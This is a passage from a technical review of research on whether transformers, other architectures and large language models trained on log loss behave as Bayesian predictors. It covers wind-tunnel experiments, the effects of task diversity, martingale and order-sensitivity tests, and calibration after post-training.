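The loss determines which forecast is best, but the network must also be able to compute that forecast, and gradient descent must find weights that do so. Researchers have kept the loss the same and found that changing the architecture, the labels on the symbols or the number of tasks in the training data can keep a network from becoming the Bayesian predictor that minimises the loss.

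### Four architectures

Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and plain MLPs on their wind tunnels, always with log loss. Mamba and the LSTM both read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. The MLP has neither attention nor a running summary. In the recall task, the network sees 16 cue–target pairs followed by three of the cues, and has to supply their targets. There are 256 possible targets, so a guess is right 0.4% of the time.

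| | Pairing task, error in bits | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The researchers explain this pattern with three operations, which they call inference primitives:

- Belief accumulation gathers evidence about something that stays fixed, such as which outputs earlier pairs have used.
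- Belief transport carries a belief forward when its object changes, as the hidden state of a Markov model does.
- Random-access binding looks up an earlier item by its content.

On this account, transformers can perform all three operations, Mamba struggles with binding, LSTMs manage only accumulation, and MLPs can't perform any of them.

This summarises the table conveniently but explains less than it seems to. Each operation has only one task to test it, so saying that LSTMs lack belief transport means little more than that they failed the hidden Markov task. They may have failed for another reason, such as being unable to read the process's probabilities from the header. A running summary of 256 numbers can easily hold five beliefs. The paper partly attributes the failure to LSTM gates that ignore content, but it also states, correctly, that these gates depend on the current input and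 the previous summary. The researchers limit their conclusions to standard training and note that special initialisation has improved Mamba's copying in other work.

Bayesian filtering doesn't require attention. Mamba, which has no softmax over positions, had half the transformer's error on the hidden Markov task, and its final-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. But this doesn't show that Mamba is better at filtering in general. It had about 40% more parameters than the transformer, and a transformer that the researchers tuned for this task had an error about 300 times smaller than Mamba's.

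The MLP's failure is harder to interpret because the paper describes its input in two ways. In one passage, the MLP receives the whole context at every prediction, flattened into a single input, but in another, about the recall task, it processes each position separately. An MLP that sees only the current position has no evidence to update on, so its failure would be trivial.

The MLP's score on the pairing task suggests that it did not use any context it had. Its average error was 1.85 bits, exactly the error of a network that always gives each of the 20 outputs equal probability, if each input is drawn at random from all 20 and can repeat. Without repeats, that network's error would be 1.11 bits. The paper says that inputs never repeat, but it also reports results for repeated inputs. The claim that MLPs fail uniformly is too strong, because the MLP did learn something in the regression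 task, where its KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast was 0.22 nats, compared with the transformer's 0.034.

### Inferring the kind of rule

Changing the labels can matter as much as changing the architecture. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) built tasks in which a network has to infer both the kind of rule that produced the data and the rule itself, a problem statisticians call model selection.

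The main task has 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. Half of the sequences come from a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around after 15. The other half come from an arbitrary pairing of inputs with outputs. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10¹³ pairings.

Suppose the first two pairs are 0→3 and 5→8, which both fit a rotation by 3. If the rule is a rotation, the first output had a probability of 1/16 and the second was then certain. If the rule is an arbitrary pairing, the first output had the same probability of 1/16, but the second had a probability of only 1/15. The evidence therefore favours a rotation by 15 to 1. After $k$ pairs that all fit one rotation, Bayes' rule gives

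$$P(\text{rotation} \mid D_k) = \frac{\frac{1}{16}}{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{(16-k)!}{16!}}$$

| Pairs seen | Odds in favour of a rotation | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2,730 to 1 | 0.9996 |

If the next input is 10, a rotation implies an output of 13, while an arbitrary pairing gives each of the 14 unused outputs the same chance. The posterior predictive probability of 13 is therefore 0.938 + 0.062/14 ≈ 0.942. Any other output would rule out a rotation. This is a form of Occam's razor. The smaller class gains probability because its predictions are much more specific, so no separate preference for simple rules is necessary.

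### The same task with different labels

Dalal and colleagues trained transformers on this task with three labelling schemes. In the first, each symbol's token was its number. In the second, they reshuffled the labels for every sequence and began it with a header giving the new order. In the third, they shuffled the labels once and kept that labelling throughout training.

| Parameters | Numbers, error in bits | Reshuffled every time | Shuffled once |
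|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 0.12 | 1.28 | 0.009 |
| 25 million | 0.008 | 1.20 | – |
| 152 million | 0.005 | 1.19 | – |
| 316 million | – | 1.17 | – |

The header contains everything needed to undo the reshuffling, so the exact Bayesian predictor predicts with the same certainty in all three versions. The versions also have the same loss and the same best achievable loss, and differ only in how hard the computation is to learn.

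The failed network's error of 1.28 bits is close to the error of about 1.27 bits that a network would have if it treated every sequence as an arbitrary pairing and so only eliminated used outputs. The failed network is therefore close to Bayesian under a prior that contains no rotations. The small improvement with size may come from the rotation that adds zero, which maps every symbol to itself. A network can detect this rotation whatever the labels are, and handling it correctly would lower the error to about 1.20 bits.

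More training didn't help. The researchers trained the 25-million-parameter network on reshuffled labels for 500,000 steps, but its error didn't change after step 10,000. Removing the header or replacing it with a wrong one made no difference, so the network evidently never learned to use it.

A transformer can learn to read the header when that is its only task. One trained only to translate reshuffled labels back into numbers reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. Another, trained to translate a label, add a number to it and translate the answer back, was right only 18.6% of the time after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Gradient descent can learn each part of this task but has great trouble combining them.

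Dalal and colleagues conclude that each token needs a stable meaning but needn't be a number. This is right, and we should expect it, because a transformer starts with a random vector for every token, so the token "7" is initially no more like a number than any other symbol is. For the same reason, numbers and once-shuffled labels should be equally easy to learn. The difference between 0.12 and 0.009 bits presumably comes from other training settings or chance.

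### Rules that survive reshuffling

Some rules, such as involutions, don't depend on the order of the symbols. An involution pairs the symbols and maps each one to its partner, so if 3 goes to 7, then 7 goes to 3. A network can detect this without arithmetic by checking whether the current input has already appeared as an output.

Dalal and colleagues trained the small transformer to distinguish involutions from arbitrary pairings. Its error was 0.011 bits with numbers as tokens and 0.009 bits with labels reshuffled for every sequence, this time without a header. It learned steadily from the start. The researchers suggest that a single attention head could do the necessary lookup, though they didn't search for one.

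In a second test, the alternative to an involution was a rule made of cycles of three, such as 3→7→9→3. Neither class contains the other, so a network can't succeed just by preferring the smaller class until the evidence rules it out. The errors were 0.077 bits with numbers and 0.076 with reshuffled labels. Both tests have the weakness that the most informative inputs always came at predictable places in the sequence. The researchers acknowledge that random placement would rule out shortcuts based on position.

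The network can fail at arithmetic even when labels are stable. Working modulo 17, the small transformer recognised rules that multiply every input by a constant, with an error of 0.03 bits. It failed on rules that both multiply and add, with an error of 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to the extra arithmetic steps, since finding the multiplier takes two pairs and a modular division. But they didn't try longer training or an easier starting mixture here, both of which had helped with rotations.

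### A long plateau

A network can appear to have failed because training stopped too early. In one run on rotations with numbers as tokens, the transformer only eliminated used outputs for 80,000 steps, then suddenly began to recognise rotations. If training had ended just before that change, its behaviour would have looked the same as that of the network with reshuffled labels.

The network learned about five times faster when rotations made up 95% of the early sequences and their share fell to 50% over the first 30,000 steps. The final task and its optimum were the same, so the difference came entirely from the path gradient descent took.

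*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains a similar plateau in transformers trained on Markov chains. These networks first predict from how common each token is, then abruptly start predicting from which tokens tend to follow the current one. The second method requires an induction head, in which one head attends to the previous token with strength $\delta$ and a later head matches the current token to earlier copies of it with strength $\beta$.

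When the strengths $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both close to zero, increasing only one hardly lowers the loss. Gibson and colleagues calculated that slight statistical regularities in sequences of length $N$ still increase $\delta$ at a rate proportional to $1/N$ and $\beta$ at a rate proportional to $(\log N)/N$. Once both are of order one, the softmax makes the loss fall steeply. The predicted wait before this drop grows as $N/\log N$, and experiments with plain gradient descent matched this prediction. Recognising rotations is a different problem, but it may also need several parts that are only useful together.

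### Learning the tasks or learning the distribution

The training data discussed so far came from freshly drawn tasks. Real training sets contain a limited number of tasks, so two predictors are reasonable candidates.

Suppose a network trains only on tosses of two coins, drawn from a population whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predictor with the lowest training loss is Bayesian, with a prior that includes only those two biases. The best predictor for a new coin from the population is also Bayesian, but its prior is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Researchers usually call the first predictor memorising and the second generalising.

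In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied whether transformers trained on squared error learn a memorising or a generalising predictor. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, and the network had to predict an output from up to 16 noisy examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising predictor.

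The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). More training data brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below the threshold and closer to the generalising predictor above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. With 2¹⁵ tasks, the network had seen nearly 4,000 sequences from each task in the standard run, so a shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain why it failed to memorise them.

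Blurred memory of the training tasks doesn't seem to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks either. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that remembers each task only approximately and tuned the amount of blur to suit new tasks, but the transformer still did better. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it. The outcome therefore depends on network size and training settings as well as the data.

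### When networks switch

Later research found that many networks adopt the generalising predictor first and abandon it afterwards. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a network's forecasts as a weighted average of the two predictors. If $w$ is the weight on the memorising one, their formula is

$$\log \frac{w}{1-w} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

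Here $N$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing their code and data. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss comes to outweigh the complexity term, and the network starts to memorise.

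The formula, with only three fitted parameters ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$), closely matched the networks' predictions in three kinds of task. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported.

Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule applied to training itself, where complexity sets the prior and the loss provides the evidence. The formula describes the drift well, but the prior is partly a fitted property of the network. The best value of $\beta$ fell as the MLPs became wider. This means that wider networks memorised more readily, which could not have been predicted from the loss alone.

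Gibson and colleagues located two thresholds for a two-layer transformer trained on $K$ Markov chains with ten states each:

| Number of chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Learns to recognise the training chains and never generalises well |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises first, then switches to recognising the training chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Probably continues to generalise however long it trains |

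The lower threshold depends on whether the network forms an induction head before it memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more. When the researchers made the induction head form more slowly, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. At 94 chains, they trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seed. Some soon learned to generalise, while others had not done so after 50,000 steps, so the seed determined which predictor a network learned.

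The upper threshold probably reflects limited capacity, because a network has to store every chain it can recognise. The figure of 7,000 is less certain because it is an extrapolation from how long networks with fewer chains took to switch.

Cagnetta and Christensen (*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, 2026) calculated when the switch should happen, without fitting any numbers to the networks. Their training documents come from $D$ topics, each a fixed list of probabilities for $K$ tokens. A document consists of $T$ independent draws from one topic. For an unseen topic, the best forecast adds one to each token's count. For a document from a training topic, the best forecast is the posterior predictive over the known topics.

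A learner has to estimate about $DK$ probabilities before it can use the topics. After $N$ documents, even an ideal learner's loss is higher than that of a predictor that knows the topics by approximately

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

Specialising therefore requires the total number of training tokens, $NT$, to be much larger than $DK$. With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and documents of 128 tokens, $NT$ equals $DK$ at 128 documents, and the ideal learner's excess loss is still about half a nat per token. The number of documents needed to learn the add-one rule doesn't depend on $D$, so when there are many topics, the network learns that rule first. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

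This calculation also casts doubt on the label "non-Bayesian". A statistician who had read only a few documents wouldn't know the topics yet, so their best forecasts would be much like the generalising network's. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising", because the specialised predictor stores the topics rather than the training documents. It still forecasts new documents on those topics correctly. They argue that the switch is inevitable as the data grow unless something limits the network's size or training. This fits the upper threshold of Gibson and colleagues, where limited capacity keeps the network generalising.

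Other recent work supports the general pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss always fell, but test loss rose when there were few tasks and fell when there were many. Other kinds of diversity matter besides the number of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses a different measure of diversity for linear functions and also finds a transition from specialised to general solutions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity using low-dimensional subspaces. In its account, networks first learn what the tasks share and then learn the differences much faster, so diversity can speed up training.

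### Necessary and sufficient causes

These experiments show that training on log loss is not enough to make a network Bayesian. The LSTM and the transformer were trained on the same loss and the same hidden Markov task, but only the transformer came close to the posterior predictive.

The Brier score has the same optimum as log loss, so log loss isn't strictly necessary either. More plausibly, gradient descent needs some loss that rewards correct probabilities, or at least correct averages.

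The form of the gradient can't explain why only some networks become Bayesian, because it is the same in the networks that fail. Defenders of the argument from the loss can reply that the failures contradict neither the theorem, which identifies the best forecast, nor Oursland's revised thesis, which concerns the form of the updates.

The results on task diversity are more awkward for the argument, because the network can do well on new tasks without reaching the target. Above the threshold, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues matched a Bayesian predictor whose prior covered all possible tasks, but the predictor that minimises their training loss has a prior covering only the training tasks. The theorem correctly identifies that minimum, but these networks did not reach it.

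Bayesian prediction in transformers is "emergent", even if the loss explains it completely, if the word means only that nobody programmed the behaviour. Oursland rejects the word for behaviour that he considers forced by the loss. Raventós and colleagues use it in a stronger sense, for an ability to solve new tasks that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't explain. Others use it for abilities that appear suddenly, as the recognition of rotations did after 80,000 steps. Neither stronger sense implies that the behaviour is unpredictable. Cagnetta and Christensen predicted how much data their transformers would need to generalise and then to specialise, but the prediction required the number of topics, vocabulary size and document length as well as the loss.

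## Do large language models behave as the argument predicts?

Large language models behave only partly as the argument predicts. On simple repeated data such as coin tosses, their forecasts are close to a Bayesian's, but they change with the order of the examples when order should make no difference. The models tend to be well calibrated after training on log loss, and less so after the later training that turns them into assistants.

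*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that neither the theory of Xie and colleagues nor the wind tunnels can establish Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts, because ordinary text has no known posterior. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, such as whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, whether its activations resemble those of small Bayesian networks, and whether a new objective changes its behaviour.

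### The martingale property

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability. Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable, and a Bayesian who knows this can't expect the next toss to move the forecast in a particular direction. Suppose again that the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 and that the first toss is a head, so the forecast for heads is 0.68. A second head would raise it to 0.765 and a tail would lower it to 0.5. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the current forecast:

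$$0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

This works for any prior. Given $\theta$, every future observation has the same distribution, so for every $k \ge 1$

$$P(X_{n+k} = x \mid D) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so the forecast for the hundredth future toss equals the forecast for the next one. This is the martingale property, and researchers can test for it without knowing the prior. They show a model some tosses, let it generate more, and check whether the proportion of heads drifts.

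The test can mislead in both directions. A forecaster who always says 0.5 will pass. A Bayesian who suspects that someone occasionally swaps the coin for the other kind will fail, because their forecasts for distant tosses drift back towards 0.5. A failure therefore shows only that the model isn't treating the data as exchangeable, and there is little in internet text to suggest that a string of 0s and 1s should be treated that way.

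### Violations in older models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Over the next 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures from that range were more frequent over 100 generated tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

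The researchers also measured how quickly each model's uncertainty shrank as the number of tosses grew. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is right if "Bayesian" means exact inference with an exchangeable prior. But failures on long runs are weaker evidence than failures on short ones because, as the researchers point out, a small chance of going off task at each step accumulates. If the chance is 1%, a model will go off task at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100.

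They also write that a model with these violations follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning, which goes too far. Any model that generates one token at a time defines a probability distribution over whole sequences, and its forecasts are the conditional probabilities of that distribution. The violations show only that the model's distribution isn't exchangeable.

### What does order cost?

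Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much log loss the violations cost. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q_g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

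where $J$, which is never negative, is the cost of using one order instead of the average.

For example, two heads and a tail from the coin above give a Bayesian forecast of 0.68 in any order. Suppose a model forecasts 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76 for the three possible orders. These average 0.68, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \| \bar q)$ is zero and all the excess loss, about 0.014 bits per forecast, comes from the forecasts changing with order. Such a model would be Bayesian in expectation but not for each ordering.

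Averaging can't increase the expected log loss of any predictor, Bayesian or not, so an improvement from averaging isn't evidence for the theory. The evidence has to come from how close the averaged forecast is to the Bayesian one. Chlon and colleagues measured this distance for Qwen2.5-7B on random sequences of two or four symbols, using a Bayesian reference that adds one half to each symbol's count.

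| Symbols seen | Distance in bits, two symbols | Distance in bits, four symbols | Probability on other tokens, two symbols | Probability on other tokens, four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.116 | 9.3% | 13.7% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.04% | 0.1% |

For single orders of 256 symbols, the distance was 0.020 bits with two symbols and 0.039 with four. Both distances were roughly half as large for a model twice the size.

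The distances leave out any probability the model gave to tokens outside the set. After four symbols from a set of two, that probability adds at least another 0.14 bits of log loss, far more than the listed 0.011. Without knowing the model's prior, we can't tell whether this is an error or the reasonable doubt of a Bayesian who hasn't yet ruled out a third symbol.

The researchers also compared the model's forecasts with raw frequencies. After four observations, they were closer to the Bayesian reference than to raw frequencies by 0.13 bits with two symbols and 0.76 bits with four. But raw frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, so almost any smoothing would beat them. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers mixed a 1% share of a uniform distribution into every forecast. The add-one rule, which is Bayesian with a different prior, fitted about as well as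 the reference. The model evidently smooths its counts about as much as a Bayesian would, but the test can't identify a particular prior.

The match was looser in linear regression. After four examples, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian forecast (0.77 bits away) than to one that ignores uncertainty about the slope (1.43 bits away). After 100 examples, it was still 0.13 bits from the Bayesian forecast. The small wind-tunnel transformer came closer than that on a similar task after only six examples.

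### Position encodings

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but have different meanings, so a language model needs information about each token's position. Position encodings supply this information, but they also let order affect predictions when it shouldn't.

Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without position encodings. The model without them pooled all positions equally before forecasting, and changing the order of the tosses didn't change its forecasts beyond rounding error. With any of four common encodings, the variance of the forecasts across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that violations of exchangeability come from the encoding, not the architecture.

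Training also matters. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the variance was 0.005, thousands of times larger than in small networks that also had positional encodings. The small networks had seen only coin tosses, so minimising log loss favoured ignoring order, whereas order nearly always matters in ordinary text. Removing the encodings from a normal language model would not make it insensitive to order, because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

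In another experiment, the researchers restarted the position count at each example without changing Qwen2.5-7B's weights. The model became more exchangeable, with variance across example orders falling 21-fold, but its predictions became slightly worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In a control task where the first example carried special information, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

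The effect of input order on log loss varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.0023 nats. When the models answered questions from several pieces of retrieved evidence, averaging over the order of the evidence lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two of the better-known claims in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) come from its original abstract and do not appear in the revised paper. One is that martingale violations are of order $(\log n)/n$ after $n$ examples, and the other is that GPT-3 reaches 99% of the theoretical entropy limit within 20 examples.

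### Newer consistency tests

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test from coins to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. On a commonsense question, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt. Further training that rewarded agreement between early and later forecasts also reduced it.

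Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's coherent belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once. When the researchers took its answer from the settled probabilities instead, it was right only 50% of the time without the five starting answers and 78% with them.

Copying could explain both results. A model that predicted each answer in proportion to how often it had already given that answer would satisfy the martingale property exactly, whatever the question. Its accuracy would depend on the answers it happened to start with.

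*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' belief updates in games of incomplete information with those required by Bayes' rule. The two were correlated early in the games, but the correlation declined as the games continued.

### Tasks with a stated or assumed prior

If researchers choose the task, they can calculate an exact posterior to compare with a language model's predictions, but the model may have a different prior. Dalal and colleagues gave frontier models the same kind of model-selection tasks they had given their small transformers. As evidence accumulated, the frontier models favoured the simpler rule, as a Bayesian would, but their error was about 55 times that of a network trained for the task.

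The factor of 55 is only a rough guide. The researchers could see every output probability of their own small network, but for the frontier models they had only the five most probable tokens or a small number of samples. If 13 outputs are equally likely, the top five cover 38% of the probability. The small network had also learned from its training data that half of all rules are rotations, but a general-purpose model has no particular reason to assign rotations that probability unless the prompt includes this information.

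Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs higher prior probability. They then showed models part of a program's behaviour and asked them to predict the rest. The best model answered 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 sets of output probabilities that the researchers could examine, 45 were further from the Bayesian forecast than a baseline that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability at every step. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the Bayesian forecast.

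Ozelim and Zenil note that the models never learned which prior the researchers had chosen, so the gap combines the effects of poor updating and a different prior. They partly avoid this problem with a limit that holds for any prior. If a Bayesian gives the true program a prior probability of $w$, and that program is deterministic, then the Bayesian's total log loss on the output can't exceed $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. On 87% of nearly 24,000 sequences, the models lost more than 10 bits. A Bayesian with these losses must have given the true program a prior probability below 1 in 1,024, which could be reasonable when there are millions of possible programs.

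A prompt can also state the prior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model receives the hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the results of experiments, then reports a posterior. Without extended reasoning, the models' answers were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. Modern reasoning models using extended reasoning came very close, regardless of the number of experiments. They wrote out the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule correctly, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

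A model that writes out Bayes' rule is doing Bayesian updating, but by applying a method described in many textbooks. The argument from the loss instead concerns inference that happens within the forward pass without anyone asking for it, and the same models did much worse at that.

### Geometry in production models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, tested nine language models for the patterns found in their wind tunnels, using three measures. Value spread is the share of the variation between final-layer value vectors that lies along the two main directions. Key orthogonality is the average absolute cosine between the columns of a head's key matrix, where zero means perpendicular. Attention focusing is the fall in the entropy of attention from the first layer to the last. The table shows four of the models, with the cosine expected for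 random columns of the same length added for comparison.

| | Pythia-410M | Phi-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value spread, mixed prompts | 99.7% | 60.6% | 51.4% | 15–20% |
| Value spread, mathematics prompts | 99.9% | 63.5% | 73.6% | about 80% |
| Average key cosine, early layers | 0.11–0.13 | 0.034–0.051 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Key cosine expected by chance | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
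| Fall in attention entropy | 82% | 86% | 31% | 20–30% |

Agarwal and colleagues expected prompts from a single subject to concentrate the value vectors along one line, as in the wind tunnels. They saw this clearly in Llama and Mistral but hardly at all in Pythia-410M and Phi-2. The paper gives two very different figures for Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, with 79.6% of the variation along the main direction in one passage and 12–25% in another. They also acknowledge that mathematics prompts have a narrower vocabulary, which could concentrate the vectors without any inference.

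If the main direction represents uncertainty, it should correlate with the entropy of the model's forecast. For mixed prompts, the correlation was 0.59 in Llama and about 0.3 in Pythia-410M and Phi-2, ignoring its sign, which is arbitrary. For mathematics prompts, it was 0.51 in Llama and about 0.15 in the other two. So the direction is related to uncertainty, but only weakly in two of the three models.

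The measurements of the keys don't support the claim that they are unusually orthogonal. The researchers report cosines 2 to 10 times smaller than random, but one of their baselines is for vectors with 64 entries, and the columns have at least 1,024. Against the correct baseline, the cosines are about 2 to 10 times larger than chance, so the columns are less orthogonal than random ones. Another baseline uses Pythia's own untrained key matrices, which have cosines of 0.35 to 0.45. Independent random weights would give about 0.025, so the untrained matrices' high cosines need an explanation before they can serve as a baseline.

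Attention focusing varied most, at 65% in one Qwen model, 24% in a larger one, and 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. The researchers attribute the differences to architecture. Low attention entropy is also ambiguous, because a head that always attends to the first token has near-zero entropy without narrowing anything down.

### A test with labelled words

The same researchers also gave models up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. They compared each model's uncertainty with that of a Bayesian who estimates what fraction of words is positive. The average entropy error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with Pythia-410M at 0.44. In every model except DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the position of the value vectors (or final-layer activations) along their main direction correlated strongly with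 the Bayesian entropy, at 0.65 to 0.80.

The entropy errors are larger than they look. If the reference is the entropy of a forecast between two labels, a forecaster who always gave both labels equal probability would have an average error of at most about 0.20 bits, lower than any of the models' errors. If the reference is the entropy of the posterior over the fraction, it measures something different from the model's uncertainty about the label, so the difference between them means little.

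A control experiment raises another problem. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the words, the movement along the main direction largely disappeared. They take this as support, arguing that shuffled labels carry no evidence. But their Bayesian reference depends only on how many labels are positive, which shuffling doesn't change. The models were apparently responding to whether the labels fitted the words' meanings, which is sensible but isn't the inference the reference describes.

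### Removing the entropy direction

To test whether models use this geometry, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with entropy from the value vectors at five layers of Pythia-410M. The correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07. Performance on the labelling task, measured by entropy error and correlation with the Bayesian posterior, changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions left the geometry intact and slightly improved performance.

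The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the model's inference but is not how the model performs it. This seems right, at least for Pythia-410M. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, so the direction carried little information about uncertainty to begin with, and the network may represent the rest elsewhere.

Chlon and colleagues had more success with a different quantity, the number of 1s in a sequence. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe recovered this count and the sequence's length almost perfectly. They then replaced a four-dimensional part of the activations for one prompt with the corresponding part from a prompt with a different count. This moved the model's preference between 0 and 1 about 85–88% of the way to its value for the other prompt, while random replacements had almost no effect.

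So the model does use its counts, which are sufficient statistics, as in Feder and Urbanke's hypothesis, and not a posterior.

### Calibration is not updating

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration can occur without Bayesian inference, and vice versa, although people often treat it as a sign of such inference. In the two-coin example, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all tosses are heads, but never learns from a toss. A Bayesian with a badly wrong prior can be poorly calibrated despite updating correctly.

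Log loss favours calibration because it is strictly proper. A model that gives its answers a probability of 0.9 but is right 70% of the time would lower its loss by changing every 0.9 to 0.7. A small change to the weights can usually make this correction, so gradient descent should remove large, systematic miscalibration well before the network learns the full posterior predictive, which is a much harder target.

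*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from tokens to the meanings of whole answers. Its theory predicts that a model trained on log loss will be calibrated about meanings if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, though it doesn't rule it out. It also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can disrupt calibration, because the model may be unable to predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

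### Before and after post-training

Developers usually turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant in two stages. Instruction tuning continues training on example conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, often using a second model trained on human preferences.

The evidence broadly fits the prediction. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

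In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% of the commonsense questions correctly when asked once, but its log loss was 3.04 nats, much worse than the 1.61 it would have scored by giving all five options equal probability. A few very confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers under log loss. Making the model more consistent didn't reliably fix its calibration. With five starting answers, the log loss fell to 0.88, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.11 to 0.20.

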